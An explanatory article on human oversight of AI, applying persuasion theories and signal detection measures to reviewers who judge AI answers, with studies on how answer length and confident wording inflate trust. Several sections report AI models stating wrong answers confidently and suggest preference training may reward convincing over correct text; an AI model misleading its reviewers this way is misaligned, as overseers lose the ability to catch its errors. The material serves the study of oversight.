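# AI oversight workflows that keep human reviewers on the central route

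## Human review of AI output and the two routes to a judgement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or is about to do, and step in when something is wrong. Regulators rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Beyond Automation* explains, in its discussion of medical AI, that this oversight includes staying alert to one's own tendency to defer to the system and being able to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

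Putting a person at the end of the process does not guarantee any of that. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Much of a reviewer's work is what they call error detection, which means spotting inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it. Success depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the reviewer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.

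The judgement also depends on what the reviewer looks at. A reviewer may check an answer's claims, or may approve it because it is long, fluent and confidently worded.

### What reviewers do

Some reviewers work before a model reaches the public. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows people several answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. Any single choice has little effect, but if raters lean towards long answers across thousands of comparisons, the adjusted model will tend to produce long answers, whether or not the extra text is correct.

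Other reviewers check advice before they act on it. A radiologist sees a suggested category beside a mammogram, or a hiring manager sees a ranking of candidates, but the person still makes the decision. Their characteristic failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. The idea comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. AI research also uses the broader term overreliance, which means accepting AI output or advice when it is wrong.

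Wrong suggestions can sharply reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how doctors respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how often a working product misleads them.

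The newest kind of review covers the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agent programs pause before a risky step until a person approves or rejects it. The reviewer may be in the middle of other work and see only a single command without its context, and a mistaken approval takes effect at once. Many requests in a day can also cause approval fatigue, in which the reviewer scrutinizes each action less.

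### The elaboration likelihood model

Psychologists had terms for this problem long before chatbots existed. By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced contradictory findings. A speaker's expertise made people easier to persuade in some experiments, harder in others and had no effect in the rest. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that researchers could resolve much of the contradiction by considering how much thinking the audience had done.

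They start by assuming that people want to hold correct views but vary in how much work they will or can put into them. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates the household's taxes under the new rules. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. The two citizens differ in elaboration, the amount of thought a person gives to the evidence and arguments that bear on a judgement.

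How much effortful thinking a person does depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the issue affects the person or when they feel responsible for the outcome. It also varies with need for cognition, a lasting tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Ability depends on knowledge of the subject, freedom from distraction and whether the material is comprehensible. A reviewer who lacks either motivation or ability falls back on shortcuts, whether they are an expert who does not care or a conscientious person who cannot read the programming language.

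Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the evidence, ranging from not at all to a full examination of every argument. Petty and Cacioppo call the two ends of this continuum the peripheral route and the central route. On the central route, a person forms a judgement by examining the evidence and arguments. On the peripheral route, the person examines little of the evidence and relies on peripheral cues, which are simple features that can sway a judgement, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. Cues have more influence when a person is less motivated or less able to examine the evidence. Most real judgements fall between the two ends and are influenced by both arguments and cues.

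Views that people reach by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than views they reach by the peripheral route. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) extends this to decisions that people make with AI help, saying that those based on surface cues are easier to make and easier to overturn.

Reviewers can put effort into a judgement without elaborating, because elaboration requires thinking about the substance of what is being judged. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to what he knows of the subject. The other has not studied, and chooses "b" because "c" was the answer to the last two questions. The second student is thinking, perhaps hard, but about test-taking rather than the subject. Similarly, a reviewer who approves an AI system's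 tenth output because it has been right nine times today is thinking about the system's record rather than the output.

### Two related theories

Shelly Chaiken, a social psychologist, independently developed a similar theory. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, set out the mature version. People prefer the least effort that will do, but they also want a certain level of confidence in a judgement, called the sufficiency threshold. If a rule such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength" gets them to that level, they stop. Otherwise they examine the evidence, if they can. On this account,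 a reviewer will look harder after noticing a contradiction, which lowers their confidence, or after learning that a patient's life is at stake, which raises the confidence they want. Besides trying to be accurate, people also reason to defend a position they already hold or to get along with others.

The most familiar account comes from cognitive psychology. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 for two kinds of mental process, and Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous. System 1 is fast, automatic and takes little effort. System 2 is slow, deliberate and limited by working memory. Psychologists call theories that divide thinking this way dual-process theories, and the two persuasion models are also examples.

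The three theories divide thinking in different ways. System 1 and System 2 differ in how a mental process runs. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish their routes by what the thinking is directed at, and they explicitly deny that the peripheral route is the same as automatic processing. The student guessing "b" is thinking deliberately, yet he is on the peripheral route. An experienced programmer, on the other hand, may see a bug at a glance and still be responding to the substance of the code. Chaiken's theory adds a rule for when people stop thinking. It also lets both modes operate at once, so a shortcut can reinforce careful reading, be overridden by it or bias it.

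Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the two routes of the elaboration likelihood model as mutually exclusive. That seems too strong, because in the 1986 text cues become relatively less important as scrutiny rises but do not disappear. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division and argue for a single route, on which cues and arguments are both evidence, some of it easier to use than the rest. The study of AI review does not have to settle this, because on any of these views a tired or underinformed reviewer will base more of the decision on whatever is easiest to take in.

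### When a cue is worth something

It can be reasonable to go by a cue. Longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more of the question, and people learn to trust experts because experts tend to be right. But a rule of thumb is less reliable than examining the evidence, and Chaiken pointed out that people who overuse such rules may more often accept conclusions they should reject and reject ones they should accept. A link between length and quality that held for one AI model also may not hold for the next.

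The same feature can also serve as either evidence or a cue, depending on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. Older smokers who worry about their health may weigh the reasons, while teenagers who do not smoke may only notice that there are a lot of them. Similarly, the length of an AI system's answer can be evidence if the task was to list every known side effect of a drug and a short list must be incomplete. A hurried rater may use the length only as a cue.

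A report's polish may also bias a careful reader. Petty and Briñol (2024) write in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that a feature can change attitudes by affecting how much people think or which thoughts come to mind. Chaiken and Ledgerwood report an experiment in which motivated readers viewed an ambiguous product description more favorably when it came from a credible source. A reviewer who expects a polished report to be sound may likewise read every line but give each questionable one the benefit of the doubt.

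Careful thought can still end in error. Petty and Cacioppo note that someone seeking the truth will not necessarily find it. The reviewer may lack a crucial piece of knowledge, or may reason well from a false premise that the AI system supplied. Getting people onto the central route is a means to better decisions, and whether the decisions are better has to be measured separately. Persuasion researchers mostly studied opinions, which had no answer key, but many AI outputs can be checked against a correct answer.

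### Strict reviewers and discerning reviewers

The most obvious measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a reviewer approves. It is misleading on its own because a reviewer who rejects everything scores zero. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, a tool from the study of perception that separates how well people can detect errors from how inclined they are to report them.

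The theory works roughly as follows. Each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs leave a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer approves whatever falls above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas. With H as the share of right outputs that the reviewer approves and F as the false approval rate, they are:

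d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

Take an invented case. Two reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
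| False approval rate (F) | 60% | 30% |
| Right outputs approved | 72 of 80 | 55 of 80 |
| Share of right outputs approved (H) | 90% | 69% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.49 − (−0.52) = 1.01 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.77 | 0.02 |

Reviewers A and B have practically the same sensitivity, although B's false approval rate is half of A's. B is stricter, and A could get much the same results by becoming more suspicious of every output. B stops six more wrong outputs than A but also rejects 17 more right ones, and makes 69 correct decisions to A's 80. B's strictness is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does nearly three times as much damage as a wrong rejection, which may well be true of an agent deleting files and is probably not true of a draft email. A reviewer who approved only 6 of the wrong outputs while still approving 72 of the right ones would be better at telling them apart,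 with a d′ of about 1.8.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course in recognising AI-generated images. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, a statistically significant gain, while their criterion moved by a small amount that could have been chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to have been in discernment, even though the training session used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught the analysts simply to answer "AI" more often.

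When reviewers answer only yes or no, researchers can calculate sensitivity at only one threshold. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of people checking matches proposed by face recognition software, asked for a rating from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). Such ratings let researchers calculate sensitivity at several thresholds and derive an overall measure that does not depend on where any one reviewer sets the threshold for a match.

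The false approval rate is still unreliable in small samples. With only 20 wrong outputs, one lucky catch changes it by five percentage points. Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the wrong outputs, since finding them is the reviewer's job. The usual solution is to use planted errors, which are known faults that someone adds to the reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches them.

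## The examination-policy experiment: telling which route a reader took

Nobody can directly observe whether a person takes the central or the peripheral route, and a reviewer who approves a sound report may not know which one they took. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) inferred the route indirectly. They varied the quality of a message's arguments separately from a cue, then checked whether people's opinions followed the arguments or the cue.

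### What the students heard

The participants were 145 University of Missouri undergraduates who received extra course credit. The experimenters told them that the university was reviewing its academic policies, that the new chancellor had asked various people for policy statements, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recordings of these statements for campus radio. Each student listened over headphones to one recording in favor of requiring seniors to take a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, a proposal that students tended to disagree with.

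Half the students learned that the chancellor wanted changes for the following year, so they might have to sit the exam themselves. The other half learned that the changes were ten years away. Some heard that the statement came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and others heard that a class at a local high school had prepared it.

The arguments also came in two versions. The strong version used statistics and other data, for example to claim that the exam had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic position. All the recordings had the same speaker and length, and each contained eight arguments.

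Afterwards the students rated the exam, and the experimenters converted the ratings to standard scores, where zero is roughly the average attitude and higher numbers are more favourable. About two years later, the experimenters surveyed another 18 students without playing them a recording. These students averaged −0.18.

| | Exam might start next year | Exam might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
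| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might face the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points on average and an expert source raised it by 0.1. Among students who would have graduated long before the exam took effect, an expert source raised support by 0.7 points and strong arguments raised it by 0.3. Only the larger effect in each group was statistically significant.

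### Why the pattern reveals the route

Agreement alone is weak evidence of which route a reader took. Students who heard strong arguments from an expert supported the exam whether it was one year away or ten, so a researcher who studied only them could not tell who had thought about the arguments. The groups differed when the quality of the arguments did not match the expertise of the source. Weak arguments from an expert produced mild support (0.25) among students with nothing at stake and opposition (−0.38) among students who might have to take the exam.

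Because the recordings were the same length and had the same number of arguments, a student could respond to the quality of the arguments only by thinking about them, but the name of the Carnegie Commission could influence someone who gave them no thought. In an earlier experiment, Chaiken (1980) found that involved participants responded to the number of arguments and uninvolved ones to how likable the speaker was. But people can notice that a message has six arguments instead of two without evaluating any of them, so the involved participants may have just used a different cue.

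The evidence for which route readers took is therefore an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Personal relevance increased the effect of argument quality (p < .02) and reduced the effect of the source (barely significant at p < .05). Strong arguments still had some effect on students with little at stake, which fits a continuum better than a switch between two routes.

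Petty and colleagues also gave the students four minutes to write down the arguments they remembered. Personal relevance did not affect how many they recalled, and recall barely correlated with agreement. The less involved students had apparently taken in the message without weighing it. Quizzing a reviewer on the contents of an AI system's report would likewise be a weak test of whether they had evaluated it, since someone can remember a claim without ever asking whether it is true.

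When a reviewer reports trusting a system, the trust may be a result of having read its output rather than a reason for accepting it. In the experiment, students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for students who heard weak ones. Describing the source as expert or not produced a smaller gap (6.8 against 5.7).

### More arguments and less attention

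In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments affects persuasion, in the closest classic analogue to a long AI answer. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite the experiment as support for a rule of thumb that length implies strength, because people who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Simply Psychology's reference article *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that additional arguments persuaded uninvolved participants almost regardless of quality, while involved participants responded only to strong arguments.

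The finding has not always held up. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later experiment that also compared nine arguments with three and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final examination questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, which would have given the involved students less to react to.

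In 1976 Petty, Wells and Brock distracted people while they heard a message, which reduced their ability to think about it rather than their motivation to do so. According to Simply Psychology, distraction makes a strong message less persuasive because it interrupts the favourable thoughts the message would have prompted. It can make a weak message more persuasive because the listener has less chance to come up with objections.

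If the same happens in AI review, interruptions will lead a reviewer to approve more wrong outputs and fewer right ones. That is a loss of sensitivity, and telling the reviewer to be more suspicious would not restore it.

### Whether the strong arguments were really strong

Petty and his colleagues chose their arguments by pretesting. An argument counted as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they mostly thought of objections. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected that this makes the central prediction true by definition. If strong arguments failed to persuade attentive people, a researcher could always conclude that the arguments had not been strong after all. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), which quotes this objection, tests the arguments against an independent standard. Two judges asked critical questions about 18 of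 the original arguments for the exam, such as whether something else could explain a reported rise in grades. The answers were unfavourable for 3% of the questions about the strong arguments and 25% of those about the weak ones.

So the pretests had picked out arguments that were better in two respects. The strong ones gave better evidence that the exam would have the promised effect, and students were also likelier to want that effect. One of the weak arguments was that the exam would increase students' anxiety. Areni and Lutz had raised this confound in 1988, in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*. Participants who judged the original arguments for them saw a difference in how desirable the effects were, but none in how likely they were.

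The 2002 paper then reports an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen, which kept the benefits of an oral final exam constant and weakened only the evidence for them. In the weak version, grades rose after a university introduced the exam, but it had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials at the same time. The evidence for higher starting salaries came from a single hotel and catering school. Some students read that their own university would adopt the exam the next year, and others read that the University of Leiden would adopt it in about ten years.

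The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among the students who might have to take the exam. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students listed were about the flaws. With 15 students reading each version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on attitudes, but the small sample does not explain why almost nobody mentioned the tutorials. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied desirability and likelihood separately and found that arguments promising more desirable effects were more persuasive.

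The Nijmegen students had a reason to care and still did not notice flaws in the evidence. This matters for AI review because many errors in AI output are of this kind. A citation may not support the sentence before it, or a calculation may leave out a cost, even when the conclusion is appealing.

### One route or two

Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel, which treats cues and arguments as the same kind of evidence, allows another reading of the 1981 results. The students learned about the source in a sentence or so, but had to follow a whole recording to judge the arguments. Perhaps the less involved students used the source because it was easy to process, and would have used a short, simple argument just as readily. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that a complicated cue, such as an expert's several-page résumé, sways only people who are thinking hard. They also argue that the difference between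 the two routes tends to disappear once cues and arguments are equally long, complex and relevant.

Defenders of the two-route theory reply that the same information can be evidence for one person and a cue for another, like the twenty reasons in the imagined cigarette advertisement. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can decide afterwards which role the information played. Researchers also rarely measure elaboration directly. They usually infer it from the effect of argument quality, the same effect that elaboration is supposed to explain.

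The factorial design is still useful if the unimodel is right, because it shows what people's judgements depended on. The dispute matters more for remedies. If ease of processing is what counts, a developer can help hurried reviewers by making the substance easier to take in, for instance by showing a failed test beside the code they are about to approve.

### The replication dispute

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether the basic pattern is reliable. The best-known dispute concerns need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, rather than personal relevance. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* summarises a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris in which students high in need for cognition were more favourable to a comprehensive exam when the arguments were strong. The strength of the arguments had less effect on students low in need for cognition.

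Many Labs 3, a large collaboration that repeated earlier experiments, did not reproduce this result in 2016. Petty and Cacioppo responded that limitations in its procedure could explain the failure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested some of those limitations and reported in 2017 that a revised procedure produced the original pattern while the Many Labs 3 procedure did not.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), a team that included members of Many Labs 3, repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The revised procedure reproduced the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality (p < .001). The effect was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found, with an f² of 0.025, so the interaction explained about a fortieth as much of the variation in attitudes as remained unexplained. The revised procedure's advantage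 over the Many Labs 3 version was not statistically significant (p = .135), but Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that a replication is hard to interpret unless it also tests competing explanations of its result. For example, a replication may fail because its materials don't measure the same thing in a new group of people. The nine-site study tested one such explanation, that the procedure had caused the failure, and found no clear support for it.

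The wider literature is more favourable to the theory. Simply Psychology reports that Carpenter pooled 134 effects in 2015 and found that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were processing centrally. A pooled estimate can be too high if journals preferred positive results, but the nine-site study is less exposed to that problem. Together, the results suggest that the pattern is real but, at least for need for cognition, small. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 315 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of the size Ebersole and colleagues found. A small trial that finds no difference between motivated and unmotivated reviewers is therefore weak evidence that motivation has no effect.

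### The same test for AI review

An experimenter can adapt the 1981 design to AI output by replacing argument quality with correctness, and the expert source with a cue such as a confident tone. The reviewer's motivation replaces personal relevance, and the experimenter might raise it with a bonus for accuracy. These three factors have to vary independently, because if the confident answers are also the correct ones, a reviewer who follows the tone will look like one who checks the facts.

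Here are some invented approval rates for reviewers with little at stake, followed by two ways in which they might respond to a bonus.

| | Right, confident | Wrong, confident | Right, hesitant | Wrong, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 84% | 78% | 58% | 48% |
| Bonus: more attention to substance | 88% | 34% | 84% | 30% |
| Bonus: more rejections | 64% | 58% | 38% | 28% |

Without a bonus, correctness raises approval by 8 percentage points on average and a confident tone raises it by 28. In the second row, correctness raises approval by 54 points and tone by 4, so the reviewers have moved towards the central route. The reviewers in the third row also approve fewer wrong outputs than before, 43% instead of 63%, but tone sways them just as much and they are no better at telling right from wrong. If the experiment measured only the false approval rate, both responses would look like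 successes.

Using correctness also answers O'Keefe's objection, since a wrong dosage is wrong whether or not anybody in a pretest noticed it. But it creates a problem that pretested arguments avoid. A reviewer who examines an output closely but lacks the knowledge to find the error will approve right and wrong versions at the same rate, like a reviewer who never looked. The experimenter therefore needs to show that comparable people can find the errors when they have enough time and a strong reason to try. Otherwise, equal approval rates could come from either inattention or inability, and more motivation would help only with inattention.

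### Auditors with human and AI specialists

Few studies have tested the theory directly on AI evidence. The most developed is Commerford and Holman's *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (2022). Auditors often rely on valuation specialists when a client's accounts contain a complicated estimate. An earlier experiment by Commerford and other colleagues had found that auditors discount the same evidence more heavily when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from a human specialist. Commerford and Holman tested whether auditors do this because they use the type of specialist as a cue when they have too little information to think about.

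The participants were 98 audit managers with an average of nearly seven years in public accounting. Each received the accounts of an invented insurance company, which had set aside $560 million for claims because its management expected people to keep driving much less than before the pandemic and have fewer accidents. The audit firm's specialist expected driving to recover further and estimated $588 million, so the reserve seemed to be $28 million too low. Each manager then proposed an adjustment to the accounts, and a larger adjustment meant greater reliance on the specialist.

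For some managers the specialist was a group of human professionals, for others the firm's own AI system. Some received a memo that only outlined the method and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an additional section on the specific factors behind the driving forecast. The average proposed adjustments, in millions of dollars, were:

| | Brief memo | More specific memo |
|---|---|---|
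| Human specialists | 19.20 | 15.74 |
| AI system | 12.76 | 16.66 |

With the brief memo, managers relied $6.4 million more on the human specialists. With the more specific memo, the difference fell to less than $1 million and was no longer significant. The theory predicts this if the extra detail let the managers judge the forecast itself. The memo's length alone does not easily explain the result, because readers who took length as a sign of strength should have relied more on both kinds of specialist, but reliance on the human ones fell.

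The statistical evidence is thin, however. Commerford and Holman tested their main prediction with a planned comparison, which was significant (p = .04). The ordinary test of the interaction gave p = .05, but they counted only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about .09. The increase for the AI system was marginal even on a one-sided test, and the decrease for human specialists was not significant.

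The more specific memo made managers treat the two sources alike, but the experiment also leaves open whether it improved their decisions. Commerford and Holman did not vary whether the specialist was right, and nobody could know how much people would drive in the future. A version with a planted error in half of the memos could test whether it did. The results do show that a cue can work against an AI system as well as for it, and a reviewer who rejects sound output because a machine produced it is also on the peripheral route.

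### Other studies that use the theory

*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* reports a laboratory study of 30 students, about half of them from chemical or environmental engineering. They read short texts on eight public issues, some of which required chemistry knowledge. AI wrote some of the texts and people wrote the others, and the experimenters swapped the labels on half of the issues. The students found texts labelled as AI-generated about as helpful as texts labelled as human. On the chemistry topics, students without that background had trouble reasoning independently and tended to rely on the texts' conclusions.

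That resembles the peripheral route, but the study could not test for it. The experimenters had checked every text for accuracy and kept only those that expert auditors rated highly, so no student had the chance to accept or reject a bad one. A student who relied on the conclusions and a student who verified them would have reached the same result.

A closer match has so far only been proposed. In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) plan three experiments with answers in the style of ChatGPT. The first varies how confident the wording is. The second varies how much detail the answer gives, which they call "elaboration", although in the persuasion literature that word refers to the reader's thinking. The third varies both confidence and accuracy, so it would test a cue and the correctness of the output together. It would fully match the Missouri design if it also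 varied how much readers have at stake.

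## Length and stated confidence: a study of how people judge chatbot answers

The length and tone of a chatbot's answer may have little to do with whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how both affect people's trust in the answer. UC Irvine (2025) announced the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in January 2025.

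### How the experiments worked

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so researchers can see the probability it assigned to its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues call this model confidence. Human confidence is how likely users think the answer is to be right, based on the text, which is normally all they see.

The experiments used three models that newer ones have since overtaken. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. The researchers picked questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

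The participants were 301 people in the United States. Each read the models' answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions they then picked an answer themselves.

One group of 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The other 179 read answers that varied in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in the length of the explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for a long explanation, 34 for a short one and about 9 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Different people saw the same question in different versions, so neither length nor stated confidence indicated whether the answer was right.

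### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Someone is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers they rate as 70% likely to be right are in fact right. To measure this, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the ratings into bands, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

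ECE = Σ (ratings in band ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The study measures discrimination, also called sensitivity, with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between human confidence and model confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in AUC. In this invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 questions right:

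| | Model confidence | Human confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 80% for 50 answers, 40 of them right | 90% for 50 answers, 30 of them right |
| Lower rating | 20% for 50 answers, 10 of them right | 70% for 50 answers, 20 of them right |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUC, counting ties as half | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The calibration gap is 0.30 and the discrimination gap is 0.20. If the reader learns that the model is often wrong and takes 30 points off every rating, the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.60 because the reader has only become stricter.

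In the real experiments, people who read the default explanations had an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models, not far above chance, while model confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the calibration gap was small on the trivia questions.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, and participants who were used to a reliable chatbot had no way of knowing that these were harder. But the harder questions would not explain why people had so much trouble telling which answers were wrong.

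### Longer explanations

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. Both differences had strong statistical support. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. In signal detection terms, length moved people towards approval without changing their sensitivity.

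Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue, citing Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment on the number of arguments. But a longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, and people may have thought about those reasons without knowing enough to judge them. Participants chose the same answer as the model on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. On the rest, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The length effect could therefore come from inability as well as inattention. An experiment that added only padding would test length as a cue more cleanly.

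The abstract of *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar pattern for explanations in general, which increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. Newer evidence on length itself is less clear. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of an AI assistant's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. However, personalisation added only 21 words to the answers, and the analysis could not separate its effect from that of the extra words. Length also affects how people vote between two models' answers, and analysts can adjust for this statistically.

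### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated certainty had a large effect on ratings. For all three models, people rated answers that began "I am sure" highest and those that began "I am not sure" lowest. Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model used each phrase only when its internal confidence justified it.

The researchers reanalyzed the existing ratings instead of running a new experiment. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" ratings when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" ratings when it was above 75%.

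| | Model confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed about one third to two thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still higher than with default explanations. They found similar improvements with another 81 people, who read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less confident.

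This improves sensitivity without moving anybody onto the central route. People still relied on a cue, but the researchers had made it informative. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell you the right one. A reviewer who relies only on the wording will approve every confidently worded mistake. For someone who can check the substance, the wording is more useful as a guide to which answers to check first.

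Models' ordinary wording is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge (expression of doubt). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Wording alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56. The mismatch Steyvers and colleagues found between a model's probabilities and the confidence its text conveys therefore persists.

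The researchers suggest two causes but tested neither. Training on human preferences may favour detailed, convincing explanations because raters like them. Alternatively, a model that has committed to an answer may then produce whatever text best supports it.

### Confident answers and missed errors

If people trust a confident answer more, they may also check it less carefully. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for this among paid online crowdworkers. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample themselves as an expert standard.

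| Style of text | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which contained the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to a handful of texts. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual errors. The table compares overall rates, so it does not show whether the crowdworkers marked the right texts. They may have become worse at noticing errors in assertive text, or only less inclined to report them.

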